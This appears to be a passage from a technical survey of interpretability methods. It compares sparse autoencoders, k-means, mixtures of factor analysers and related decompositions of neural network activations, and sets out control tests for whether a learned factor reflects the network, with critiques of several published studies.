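A set of directions that outnumbers the neurons is called an *overcomplete dictionary*, and the usual tool for learning one is the sparse autoencoder. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used a simple version with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector x into feature scores f, and the decoder turns the scores back into an approximation of x:

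f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

The matrix E has one row per feature, b and c are learned offsets, and each dᵢ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts all of these to minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the scores.

This is nearly the objective of Hoyer's non-negative sparse coding, except that the directions can have negative weights. The larger difference lies in how the two methods get the scores. Sparse coding searches for the best scores for each observation, whereas an autoencoder applies the same formula to all of them. In the toy layer, with b set to zero and the directions left at their original lengths, the following encoder works:

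A = ReLU(neuron 1 − neuron 2)
B = ReLU(neuron 2 − neuron 1)
D = ReLU(neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 3)

The autoencoder reproduces (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3) exactly, with at most one active feature each time. The offset of −3 and the ReLU keep D's score at zero when A or B appears alone, which no weighted sum could do. But when A and D appear together, the activation is (5, 4) and the encoder gives D a score of 6 instead of 3, so the reconstruction is (8, 7). Training can only adjust the weights to keep such errors small on average.

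Bricken and colleagues tried several more exact methods before settling on the autoencoder. Finding the sparsest scores for a given dictionary is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient algorithm for every case. They also worried that a powerful search might recover features that the network itself cannot use. An autoencoder's encoder is similar to a layer of the network, so it should be able to extract roughly the same features as the next layer could.

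Training these autoencoders takes much more computation than the classical methods. Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with a single layer of 512 MLP neurons and trained autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. The largest dictionary requires about 134 million weights in the encoder and decoder, while PCA on the same layer needs only a covariance matrix with about 131,000 distinct entries. The features seemed sharper to the researchers when they used more training data. During training, they had to keep resetting features that had stopped activating. They also looked for a single measure of whether an autoencoder had worked, like test error for most networks, but did not find a satisfactory one.

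### A comparison on factual knowledge

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, compared autoencoder features with PCA, ICA and random directions as units for studying how a model recalls facts. They ran Gemma-2 2B and 9B on sentences that stop just before a fact, such as the capital of Flanders or the maker of the Fiat Grande Punto, and decomposed the MLP activations.

The autoencoders came from the public Gemma Scope collection. Their encoders replace the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The penalty depends on how many features are active, not on how large their scores are, so it does not shrink the scores as Hoyer's does.

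To measure a method's effect on recall, Chen and colleagues zeroed every feature whose score was above 30 per cent of the largest, rebuilt the activation, and recorded what share of the correct answer's probability the model lost. They measured interpretability much as Cunningham and colleagues had. GPT-4o-mini was shown a feature's three strongest examples from a sample of 20, then predicted the feature's scores on six examples.

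In the 9B model, removing autoencoder features reduced the correct answer's probability by about 78 per cent, roughly 1.3 times the reduction from removing ICA components. The autoencoder features' interpretability score was about 0.64, roughly twice that of the ICA components. The table gives the autoencoders' advantage over each alternative as a standardised difference (Cohen's d), where values above 0.8 conventionally count as large.

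| Alternative | Recall, 2B | Recall, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.70 | 0.99 | 1.29 | 1.27 |
| ICA | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Random directions | 2.94 | 3.81 | 1.64 | 2.09 |

ICA is the closest competitor in all four columns, by a wide margin in three. However, Chen and colleagues report four times as many ICA components as neurons, and four times as many random directions at right angles to one another. Neither is possible, so it is unclear what they compared the autoencoders with. They also list training settings for an autoencoder with a sigmoid activation, which does not match the Gemma Scope autoencoders they say they used.

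The recall test also fails to control for reconstruction error. Chen and colleagues compared the model's answer after removing features with its answer on the original activation. An autoencoder never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so some of the lost probability may come from reconstruction error rather than from the missing features. Comparing against an activation rebuilt with every feature left in would separate the two effects.

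They also conclude that dictionary size matters little. When they multiplied the number of features by eight, about 88 per cent of the active features stayed in the corresponding part of the list. This is puzzling because the order of an autoencoder's features is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect related features to appear in matching places in separately trained dictionaries. The result is weak evidence for using one size instead of another.

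### Clusters of activations

An autoencoder describes every activation with the same set of directions, whereas clustering divides the activations into groups. The standard algorithm, k-means, starts with K centres, assigns each observation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its observations, and repeats the last two steps. In the original toy layer, four clusters reproduce the four kinds of observation exactly.

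K-means can be viewed as an extremely sparse decomposition, in which one component is active at a time and always at full strength. It can have more clusters than there are neurons, but each cluster corresponds to a combination of features. The toy layer therefore needs four clusters for two features, and 20 independent features that can each be present or absent have more than a million combinations.

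Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, applied k-means clustering to an early layer of a ResNet50 image classifier and used each cluster's centre as a direction. They scored each direction by using another image model to measure how similar its five strongest images were to each other. The clusters scored higher than neurons, PCA, ICA, NMF and a small sparse autoencoder. Using 128, 256 or 512 clusters for the layer's 256 channels made no difference.

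The measure probably favours clustering, which groups similar activations by design. Klindt and colleagues found that clusters also scored higher than neurons in networks with random weights, so at least some of the advantage does not depend on training.

### Mixtures of factor analysers

K-means ignores all variation within a cluster. A mixture of factor analysers describes that variation by fitting a separate factor model around each centre. *From Directions to Regions*, by Shafran, Geiger, Geva and three others, applies this older statistical method to language models. For an activation x in region k, the model is

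x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

The vector μₖ is the region's centre, or *centroid*. Wₖ holds the region's own loadings, z gives the activation's coordinates within the region, and ε is noise. The factors z and the noise ε are Gaussian, so each region is a Gaussian cloud with covariance WₖWₖ′ + Ψ, where Ψ holds the noise variances shared by all regions. The mixture weight πₖ is the expected share of activations from region k.

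The probability that an activation belongs to region k is the region's *responsibility* for it:

Rₖ(x) = πₖpₖ(x) / (sum of πⱼpⱼ(x) over all regions j)

Here pₖ(x) is the density of region k's cloud at x. An activation can therefore belong to a region whose centroid is not the nearest, if it is displaced from that centroid in a direction along which the region varies.

For example, suppose D's strength in the toy layer varies around 3 with a standard deviation of 1, and the mixture has four equally weighted regions with centroids at (0, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 3). Each neuron has a noise variance of 0.1, and only the last region has a loading, (1, 1). An activation of (2, 2) is closer to (2, 1) and (1, 2) than to (3, 3), so k-means would put it in one of those two clusters. In the mixture, the region around (3, 3) has a responsibility of 0.91 for this activation. The estimated coordinate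 along that region's loading is −0.95, which reconstructs the activation as (2.05, 2.05).

The mixture still can't distinguish D at strength 3 from A and B together, since both fall exactly on the same centroid. It also has no direct way to combine regions, so independent features that occur together need either a region for the combination or loadings that cover it.

The researchers trained 12 of these mixtures, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each region had 10 factors, so the largest mixtures contain 32,000 centroids and 320,000 loading vectors. These are far more vectors than each layer has coordinates, but the mixtures describe each activation mainly with one centroid and 10 local coordinates.

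1. They ran k-means on a random sample of 4 million residual-stream activations and used the cluster centres as the initial centroids.
2. They gave all regions equal weights, drew the loadings at random and set every noise variance to 1.
3. They adjusted all the parameters together by gradient descent on 100 million activations, to make the activations as probable as possible under the model.

Starting from random activations instead of k-means took slightly fewer training steps but ended with a worse fit. Completely random centroids took about 40 per cent more steps than k-means and often gave poor solutions.

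### Broad and narrow regions

Some regions were narrow, such as one for the token "National", while others were broad, such as one for genres of film and fiction. In Gemma, mixtures with more regions had a larger share of narrow ones. Llama's regions remained mostly broad, even when there were 32,000 of them. The researchers suggest that Gemma's activations cluster more by token and Llama's more by meaning.

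GPT-5-mini did the labelling. In a check of 29 regions, it agreed perfectly with three human annotators on whether a region was broad or narrow. Agreement was much lower on whether a loading tracked meaning or surface form, with the humans' average kappa only 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). This makes the finding that larger mixtures have more loadings related to meaning less secure.

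A single region seldom covers a whole theme. For example, happiness and surprise had separate regions close together. Among 670 regions from the mixtures of 8,000, 61 per cent shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, but only 20 per cent shared it with all three. To find everything a layer represents about emotions, a researcher would have to examine several regions, much as an autoencoder user has to collect related directions.

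*From Directions to Regions* reports that, on average, 75 per cent of the autoencoder features active on a token were not directly interpretable from the context. To compare autoencoders with mixtures, the researchers decomposed 50 activations with each method and added up the lengths of the parts that annotators or a language model judged interpretable. These parts made up 96 per cent of the total for the mixtures and 29 per cent for the autoencoders.

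However, the two methods were tested differently. For the autoencoders, a language model judged whether a feature's published description was relevant to the token and its context, so a good feature with an inaccurate description would fail. A mixture's decomposition had only two parts, the centroid and the offset from it, and human annotators judged the offset by comparing the activation with its nearest and furthest neighbours in the region. The figures are good evidence that a long list of autoencoder features is hard to read, but weaker evidence that most of those features are meaningless.

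The mixtures also lose information by using so few coordinates. The table gives the mean squared reconstruction error on 10 million activations from Wikipedia, where lower is better.

| Layer | Autoencoder | Mixture, 1,000 regions | Mixture, 32,000 regions | K-means, 32,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.800 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.477 | 5.966 |
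| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.066 |

The researchers write that autoencoders had lower errors in all settings, but in their reported results the autoencoders do better in half of the settings and the largest mixtures do better in the other half. Adding local factors to centroids clearly helps, since k-means, which uses only centroids, has errors 1.3 to 1.5 times as large as those of a mixture of the same size.

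### Why the subspace is the unit

Each region contains an ordinary factor model, so it has the same rotation problem as before. The data can determine the 10-dimensional subspace through the centroid, but not the individual axes within it.

Some individual loadings still look meaningful. In a Llama region about superheroes, one loading promotes words about Superman and another promotes words about Batman and his city. But another training run could fit the data equally well with mixtures of these axes. The researchers acknowledge that a single loading may not correspond to a single concept, although their labels for meaning and surface form depend on these axes.

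Their test with nearest and furthest neighbours avoids the problem. Rotation doesn't change the distances between points, so an activation has the same neighbours whichever axes training produces. If its neighbours share a concept that distant activations in the region lack, the subspace separates that concept, even if no single axis does.

Interpreting regions this way also assumes that the activations form roughly Gaussian groups and that 10 dimensions are enough for each group. A feature that occurs in many regions has no common direction in the model, because each region learns its own loadings. The model also assigns a region to an activation unlike anything in the training data, because the responsibilities always add up to 1. A high responsibility therefore doesn't mean that the region fits well, so the researcher should also check the reconstruction error.

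### Localisation and steering

The researchers tested smaller mixtures on two tasks from MIB, the benchmark that checks whether replacing selected components changes a model's answer as a hypothesis predicts. They trained these mixtures on the benchmark's own examples. The mixtures had 25 or 50 regions for facts about cities (RAVEL) and 100 or 250 for the colour questions (MCQA). The table shows the percentage of successful replacements at each method's best layer.

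| Variable | PCA | Autoencoder | Mixture | Single coordinates | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma: language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma: country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma: position of answer | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama: continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
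| Llama: language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama: country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| Llama: position of answer | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

The mixtures beat the autoencoders in every row and PCA in all but one. On the continent task they slightly outperform even distributed alignment search. Their scores are slightly inflated because the researchers tried several sizes and reported the best combination.

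It is less clear that the mixture's regions explain its results. On the facts about cities, a single factor model for the whole layer did as well as the mixture. On the colour questions, the single model scored only about 35 per cent in both networks, which the researchers take as evidence that complex variables require local structure. But the single model had only as many factors as one region of the mixture, at most 50. PCA also uses one global set of directions, and it scored 77.9 and 74.3 per cent on the same questions, so the single model may have scored poorly because it had too few factors.

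Removing the loadings gives more direct evidence about what the mixture uses. With only the centroids in Gemma, the scores for facts about cities hardly changed, but the score for the position of an answer fell from 80 to 39 per cent. A city's continent can evidently be identified from the region its activation falls in, but the position of an answer depends on variation within regions.

For steering, the researchers moved activations part of the way towards a centroid:

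x ← (1 − α)x + αμₖ

They tested 250 centroids per mixture, using the same prompt and scoring as the semi-NMF study. The median score was roughly double that of the autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, except at layer 8. The text expressed the intended concept more strongly but was usually somewhat less fluent. Adding regions did not consistently improve the results, and both prompting and a supervised steering method did better.

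The scores depended heavily on how the researchers applied the centroid. In a separate trial at layer 18 of Gemma, moving towards the centroid scored 0.24 on average, but adding it to the activation as a direction scored only 0.12. Autoencoder features, added in the usual way, scored 0.195, so moving towards the centroid beat them on average in this trial, but by much less than a factor of two.

In *MAxBench*, another group (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) examined more generally how useful a location in activation space is. They tested ten methods in four models on concepts with many instances, such as animals, countries and days of the week. They drew random points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activations towards those points, and checked whether the resulting text stayed on the concept and covered its full range.

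Subspaces with an offset from zero steered more reliably and covered more instances than single directions or subspaces through zero. Most of the advantage came from the offset rather than the choice of directions. No method consistently beat prompting. For PCA and factor analysis, Appapogu and colleagues used the concept's average activation as the offset. AxBench steered with PCA without such an offset, which may partly explain why PCA did so badly there.

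## Testing whether a factor belongs to the network

A factoring method returns factors for any table of numbers, even one filled with noise. A factor may look meaningful even if it reflects the dataset, the random starting values or the method's rule for choosing directions rather than the network. The tests below go roughly from fastest to slowest, so an analyst can discard many factors before running the slow tests.

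### Why striking examples are not enough

People usually start to believe in a factor when its strongest examples look alike. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that this kind of evidence has misled the field before. One case is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. Earlier researchers had randomised the network's weights and found that many saliency methods still gave almost the same maps. Many maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all, and they looked convincing because people pay attention to edges too.

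Examples can mislead about single neurons as well. If a neuron responds to images of random static, a program that searches for its ideal image may return a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static. According to Leavitt and Morcos, people tend to assume that such a picture is typical of what activates the neuron, that the neuron does a distinct part of the network's job, and that other neurons behave similarly.

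Comparisons with random directions and untrained networks directly address the saliency problem, because they show how convincing the examples would be if the network had learned nothing. Removing a factor tests whether it does a distinct job. To check whether the examples are typical, the analyst has to look at weak scores as well as strong ones, and at randomly chosen factors as well as the most striking ones.

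### Random directions

The easiest control is to score random directions the same way as the factors. A factor fails if its score falls within the range of the random directions' scores.

The control matters a great deal in small layers. In the toy layer, 71 per cent of random directions give scores that correlate at more than 0.8 with A or B, ignoring sign, so a correlation of 0.8 would not distinguish a factor from a random direction.

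Large dictionaries have a different problem because some of their many directions will fit a concept by chance. To measure this effect, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, then trained others in which one part stayed random. In the "frozen decoder" version, the directions kept their random starting values and only the encoder learned. In the "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

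The soft-frozen autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones. They explained 79 per cent of the variance, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary ones. A language model using descriptions of their features to predict when each feature would be active was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for ordinary ones. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard tests are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features.

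The soft-frozen version is not fully random. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, so one that starts at right angles to a feature can end with a cosine of 0.6 to it. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.1 in a layer of this width. The strictly frozen version is a better control, and it did clearly worse on two measures. It explained only 0.58 of the variance, and it scored 0.57 to 0.62 on a test of editing facts by swapping features between cities, where ordinary autoencoders scored 0.72 to 0.74. But at one setting, the frozen and ordinary versions both reached 0.70 when classifying text with the single best feature. A good probing score for one feature out of tens of thousands is therefore very weak evidence that the feature belongs to the network.

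Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four kinds of autoencoder each explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, almost all of them common. The fourth, called TopK because it keeps only the k largest scores for each activation, recovered 43 per cent.

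### An untrained network

Activations along random directions in a trained network still reflect what the network has learned. To test whether a factor depends on that learning, the analyst can randomise the network's weights and refit the method. If the same kind of factor appears, the inputs or the architecture can account for it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on three versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters: the trained models, the models before training, and models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder, then used the descriptions to decide which marked tokens in a set of passages were marked correctly.

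The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in smaller ones. As a further control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model a new random vector for each token, so a word had a different vector every time it appeared. Scores then fell almost to chance.

The likely reason is that text already has structure, since each word appears in a small share of passages, and a random network preserves much of that pattern. A feature that responds only to "water" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues therefore measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers activated on a wider range of tokens, whereas in random models they still activated on only one or a few.

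This concern applies to many of the word-specific components in the *ICA Lens* audit, which had no untrained network for comparison. It is less worrying for AlphaZero. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which autoencoders extracted much more structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. They suggest that useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, are not sparse in the input the way words are.

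Tests that use labelled concepts separate trained from random networks better than automated descriptions do. *SAEBench* (2025) compared autoencoders fitted to trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. Those fitted to the trained version scored much higher on most of the labelled-concept tests but only slightly higher on automated descriptions. Those fitted to the random version scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, a feature-removal task. ICA had done well against autoencoders on this kind of task, so its result also needs an untrained control.

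### Refitting and matching the factors

A factor that belongs to the network should reappear when the analyst refits the method. PCA has no random starting values, so refitting it is only a test if the data are new. Components with nearly equal eigenvalues will mix differently in each new sample. For NMF, ICA and autoencoders, the analyst should change the seeds as well as the data.

Each run returns its factors in an arbitrary order, so the analyst has to pair them up. One way is to compute the cosine similarity of every factor in one run with every factor in the other, then use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. For PCA and ICA, the analyst should ignore the sign of the similarity. *Position* (2025) recommends reporting the average similarity of the matched features, which approaches 1 when two runs agree.

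Researchers often count a cosine of 0.7 as a match, though it allows the two factors to point 45 degrees apart. In the toy layer, one run of NMF might return the true directions, (2, 1) and (1, 2), while another returns the two neuron axes. The matched pairs would pass with a cosine of 0.89, although only one run found A and B. In a layer with thousands of neurons, a cosine of 0.7 is far above chance, but it doesn't mean the two factors are the same.

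Sparse autoencoders do worse on this test than many people expected. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder direction both matched it to the same feature in the other autoencoder, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The pairs shared 42 per cent of 32,768 features in Pythia-160M and 30 per cent of 131,000 features in Llama 3 8B.

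Adding more runs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one of them still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions, so an easily described feature can be missing from the next run. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87, but the feature matched to it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10.

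Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the exercise with 96 seeds on one layer of GPT-2. They used a more lenient rule, which compares only the decoder directions, to calculate how often each feature reappeared. The table shows the share of features that reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs and the share that reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

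| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Explained variance | Nearly always return | Almost never return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90% | 60% | 3.8% |

The plain ReLU autoencoder is the most stable but explains the least variance. TopK is the least stable, but it was the best at recovering the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. JumpReLU was among the three methods that did badly on that test. Stability alone is therefore not a good basis for choosing a method. In the toy layer, for example, PCA is stable but never finds A or B.

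Longer training doesn't solve the problem. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders on up to 10 billion tokens, and about 8 per cent of the features still almost never reappeared. But removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned word fragments far more often than descriptions of stable ones did.

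Stability across seeds distinguishes trained networks from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted autoencoders to a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable factors fell sharply, even though automated descriptions could still score highly. The two tests therefore catch different failures, and both are worth running.

Many unstable features may be different axes for the same subspace, as in the rotation problem of factor analysis. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The ordinary features reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by the unstable features of one run also fitted those of another run well. However, the effective size of that subspace is about 60 per cent of the layer's dimensions, so considerable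 overlap would occur by chance. If single factors fail to match but their joint subspace matches better than random subspaces of the same size, the analyst can still report the subspace.

A low match doesn't always undermine conclusions about the whole layer. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve equations from physics. Autoencoders trained with different seeds had an average matched cosine of only about 0.35, but the measure of how localised the causal effects were changed little when the networks themselves were retrained.

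Researchers have started trying to reduce this instability. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, replaced the encoder's fixed formula with a search for the best scores for each activation, which Bricken and colleagues had decided against. Agreement between dictionaries from different seeds was 17.6 per cent higher than the average for six kinds of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, kept those that reappeared most often and trained briefly from that starting point, with almost no loss of explained variance. Anyone who has fitted a method several times can do a simple version of this by keeping only the factors that recur across runs.

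### Factors in other networks

Retraining the network with a new seed is a harder test than rerunning the factoring method on the same network with a new seed, because training might reach a different solution. Chen and Bonner (2024), in *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, applied this test to principal components of image networks. For each component, they predicted its scores from another network's activations by linear regression, checked the prediction on held-out images and took the median correlation over all the other networks. They call the result the component's *universality*.

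The comparison covered three groups of networks: 20 copies of one network trained from different seeds, 19 networks with different architectures, and 9 with the same architecture but different training tasks. The results were similar in each group. Most components had a universality near 0, and a few were close to 1. Components with high variance tended to be more universal, but scores varied widely even among the ten highest-variance components in a layer.

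Untrained networks also shared some components, which reflect the images themselves, such as broad gradients of light and dark. To separate these from what networks learn, Chen and Bonner grouped images by their scores on the 100 most universal components near the end of the network and compared the groupings with the meaning of the images' captions. The correlation was 0.35 for the trained networks, 0.03 for the untrained ones and 0.00 for the 100 least universal components of the trained networks. The most universal components were also the easiest to predict from brain scans of people viewing the same images, but this was much less true in untrained networks.

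High universality shows that other networks contain the same information, but they may arrange it differently. Suppose another network has one neuron for A and another for B. Linear regression on those neurons predicts the toy layer's sum component perfectly, so a mixture of two features would get the maximum score. Chen and Bonner also matched each component to its single best predictor, without regression, and report a similar overall pattern. Low universality is weaker evidence against a factor, since a real factor can be peculiar to one network.

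### Removing or changing the factor

The tests so far are about what the activations contain. To find out whether the network uses a factor, the analyst has to change it and measure the effect on the output. The analyst usually sets the factor's score to zero or its average, amplifies it, or copies in its value from another input.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to make such a test more informative. The claim that feature-selective neurons are the "foundation" of a network can't be falsified, because it makes no definite prediction. The claim that such neurons exist can be falsified, but finding some is little evidence that they matter. It is better to predict that removing them will lower accuracy. Their strongest version predicts that removing neurons selective for curves will hurt the recognition of round objects, and will hurt it more when the neurons are more selective. They also include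 a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on combinations of neurons. If it does, removing a direction that represents curves but doesn't align with any single neuron should do more harm than removing single neurons.

Removing a component can easily have an effect even when the interpretation of it is wrong, so it matters where the damage appears. Suppose the next layer uses only A from the toy layer, computed as two thirds of neuron 1 minus one third of neuron 2. An analyst believes that the network uses the sum component to count features, and removes it by subtracting each activation vector's projection onto (1, 1).

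| Features present | Activations after removal | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| A only | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| B only | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0 | −0.5 |
| both | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The next layer ignores the count, but removing the sum component still changes the output whenever a feature is present, because that component isn't at right angles to the direction that the next layer reads. This change can look like evidence that the network uses the count. Removal also creates negative activations, which a layer ending in a ReLU never produces, so part of any effect may come from giving the network activations unlike those it was trained on.

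The table shows the mistake, because a network that counted features should treat A and B alike. Such a check is possible only if the analyst writes down in advance which inputs and outputs should change and which should not. Shafran and colleagues' neurons for single days of the week nearly passed this kind of check. As a control, the analyst should also remove random directions with as much variance as the factor, which the AlexNet comparison of components and neurons did not do.

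Searching through many factors can also mislead, because a large enough set of directions can produce the desired change in the output even if no single direction means anything. In Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, a trained mask selected which features to swap, and it still scored about 0.6 when the features were frozen random directions.

When removing a neuron has little effect, the result is also hard to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos describe a well-known "sentiment neuron" in a text model. When other researchers later removed it, the model detected sentiment almost as well as before. The neuron may have been unimportant, or other neurons may have carried the same information. Removing a neuron after training also can't show whether the network needed to develop it. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos had earlier trained image networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively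 to one class. The networks did about as well without the selectivity, and sometimes better.

### Can people see the pattern?

If a factor is meant to help people understand the network, people should be able to recognise what it responds to. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised March 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale than the AlexNet study. They recruited 481 people online and collected 16,835 responses about two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They analysed the answers of 392 people, after excluding those who failed attention checks or were far too fast or slow.

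The test used 80 neurons from each network, spread over 43 layers of ResNet50 and 11 of VGG16. For each neuron, NMF split the layer's activations on the 300 images that activated the neuron most into ten factors. The neuron was then compared with the factor that was most often the strongest of the ten. ResNet50's output was about as sensitive to the factors as to the neurons, and VGG16's was slightly more sensitive to the factors.

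In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right that strongly activated a neuron or factor, nine contrasting images on the left and two new images in the middle. The participant had to choose which new image belonged with those on the right. Guessing would be correct half the time. Each participant saw images for only neurons or only factors.

In the first experiment, the images on the left were chosen only for their very low activation. Colin and colleagues noticed that people could often succeed without seeing any pattern. If the left side was full of monkeys, a participant could reject the new image of a monkey and still have no idea what the images on the right had in common. Earlier studies with the same design have this weakness too.

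For the second and third experiments, they therefore used the images' category labels to look for weakly activating images of the same kinds of object as those on the right. When there was no exact match, they used broader categories. This worked for all but one unit, which they left out. Their own inspection of the trials suggests that the control only partly solved the problem.

| Experiment | Network | Objects matched | Correct with NMF factors | Correct with neurons |
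|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet50 | no | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| II | ResNet50 | yes | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| III | VGG16 | yes | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People were right about the factors more often than the neurons in every comparison, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 1.5 points either side. In ResNet50, matching the objects widened the gap from 4.7 to 8.9 points, so the confound had probably favoured the neurons. People were still right about the neurons more than three quarters of the time.

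Colin and colleagues also conclude that the advantage of factors over neurons grows in deeper layers. They report correlations between accuracy and depth, not an accuracy for each layer. For factors, the correlation was 0.35 in ResNet50 and 0.38 in VGG16. For neurons, it was 0.09 and 0.24, neither of which was significant after correcting for multiple tests. But a significant correlation for factors and a non-significant one for neurons don't show that the two differ. With about 80 units in each group, the difference between the correlations is not significant in either network under a standard test, so the study doesn't establish the trend, though it is plausible.

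The choice of unit also changed which network looked easier to understand. People did better with ResNet50's factors than with VGG16's, but there was no significant difference between the networks' neurons. Colin and colleagues explain this by superposition, which they estimate with an *axis-alignment score*. For a direction d with one weight for each of p neurons, the score is

(√p − sum of |weights| / length of d) / (√p − 1)

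The sparsity measure is 1 when a direction uses a single neuron and 0 when it uses all neurons equally. It averaged 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's factors are spread over more neurons.

That difference is statistically clear but weak evidence about superposition. The toy layer has two features and two neurons, so it has no superposition, yet the true directions score only 0.18. The neuron axes fit the same activations exactly and score 1. The score therefore depends partly on which of several equally good factorisations the algorithm returns.

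Colin and colleagues call their measure *visual coherence*. It shows whether people can spot something that a unit's strongest images share and recognise it in another strong image. It doesn't show that two people have the same pattern in mind, or that the network responds to the pattern they see. If every image on the right shows a yellow tram, people can choose correctly regardless of whether the factor responds to trams, yellow or overhead wires. The measure also doesn't cover moderate activations, because the strong images all came from the top 150 for each unit.

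The experiments did not include an untrained network, and Klindt and colleagues' clusters looked more coherent than neurons even in networks with random weights. The factors were also selected in a way that favored them. Each was the most frequently dominant of ten fitted to images that already had something in common, whereas factoring a whole layer also produces many weaker factors. Colin and colleagues leave factors from whole layers to future work.

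## Interpreting a factor that has no human name

A factor can pass all of these control tests and still match nothing that people have a word for. The hope of finding such factors is a major reason to work without a list of concepts.

PCA, NMF, ICA and ordinary sparse autoencoders use no concept labels, so they are supposed to be able to find factors that have no human name. But people still choose the dataset, which can affect the factors. In the toy layer, for example, PCA returned almost exactly A's direction once B was rare in the data. People also choose the constraint and the number of factors, and afterwards they decide which factors to present and how to describe them.

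McGrath and colleagues studied AlphaZero primarily to learn whether the network's activations relate to human chess concepts. In the 2022 journal version of the study, they treat the NMF factors they could interpret as further support for the view that the network encodes concepts people can understand. These factors do show that it encodes some, but the researchers described the ones they could interpret, so the selection can't show how much of the network fits human concepts.

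Researchers can also use human concepts to choose between decompositions. *Playing Dumb* (2026) fits sparse autoencoders to Maia-2, a chess network that imitates players of different strengths. The researchers tracked how well single features matched 93 labelled chess concepts, stopped training when the match no longer improved, and kept the version with the best overall match. This was reasonable because a low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary captures anything about chess, but it would favour a dictionary full of familiar features over one full of real features that have no name. *ProtSAE* (2025), which decomposes protein networks, uses labels in the training itself.

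### Familiar concepts, new features and artefacts

A factor may lack a name because nobody thought to test whether it matches a familiar concept, because the network represents something people have no word for, or because the factor is an artefact of the method.

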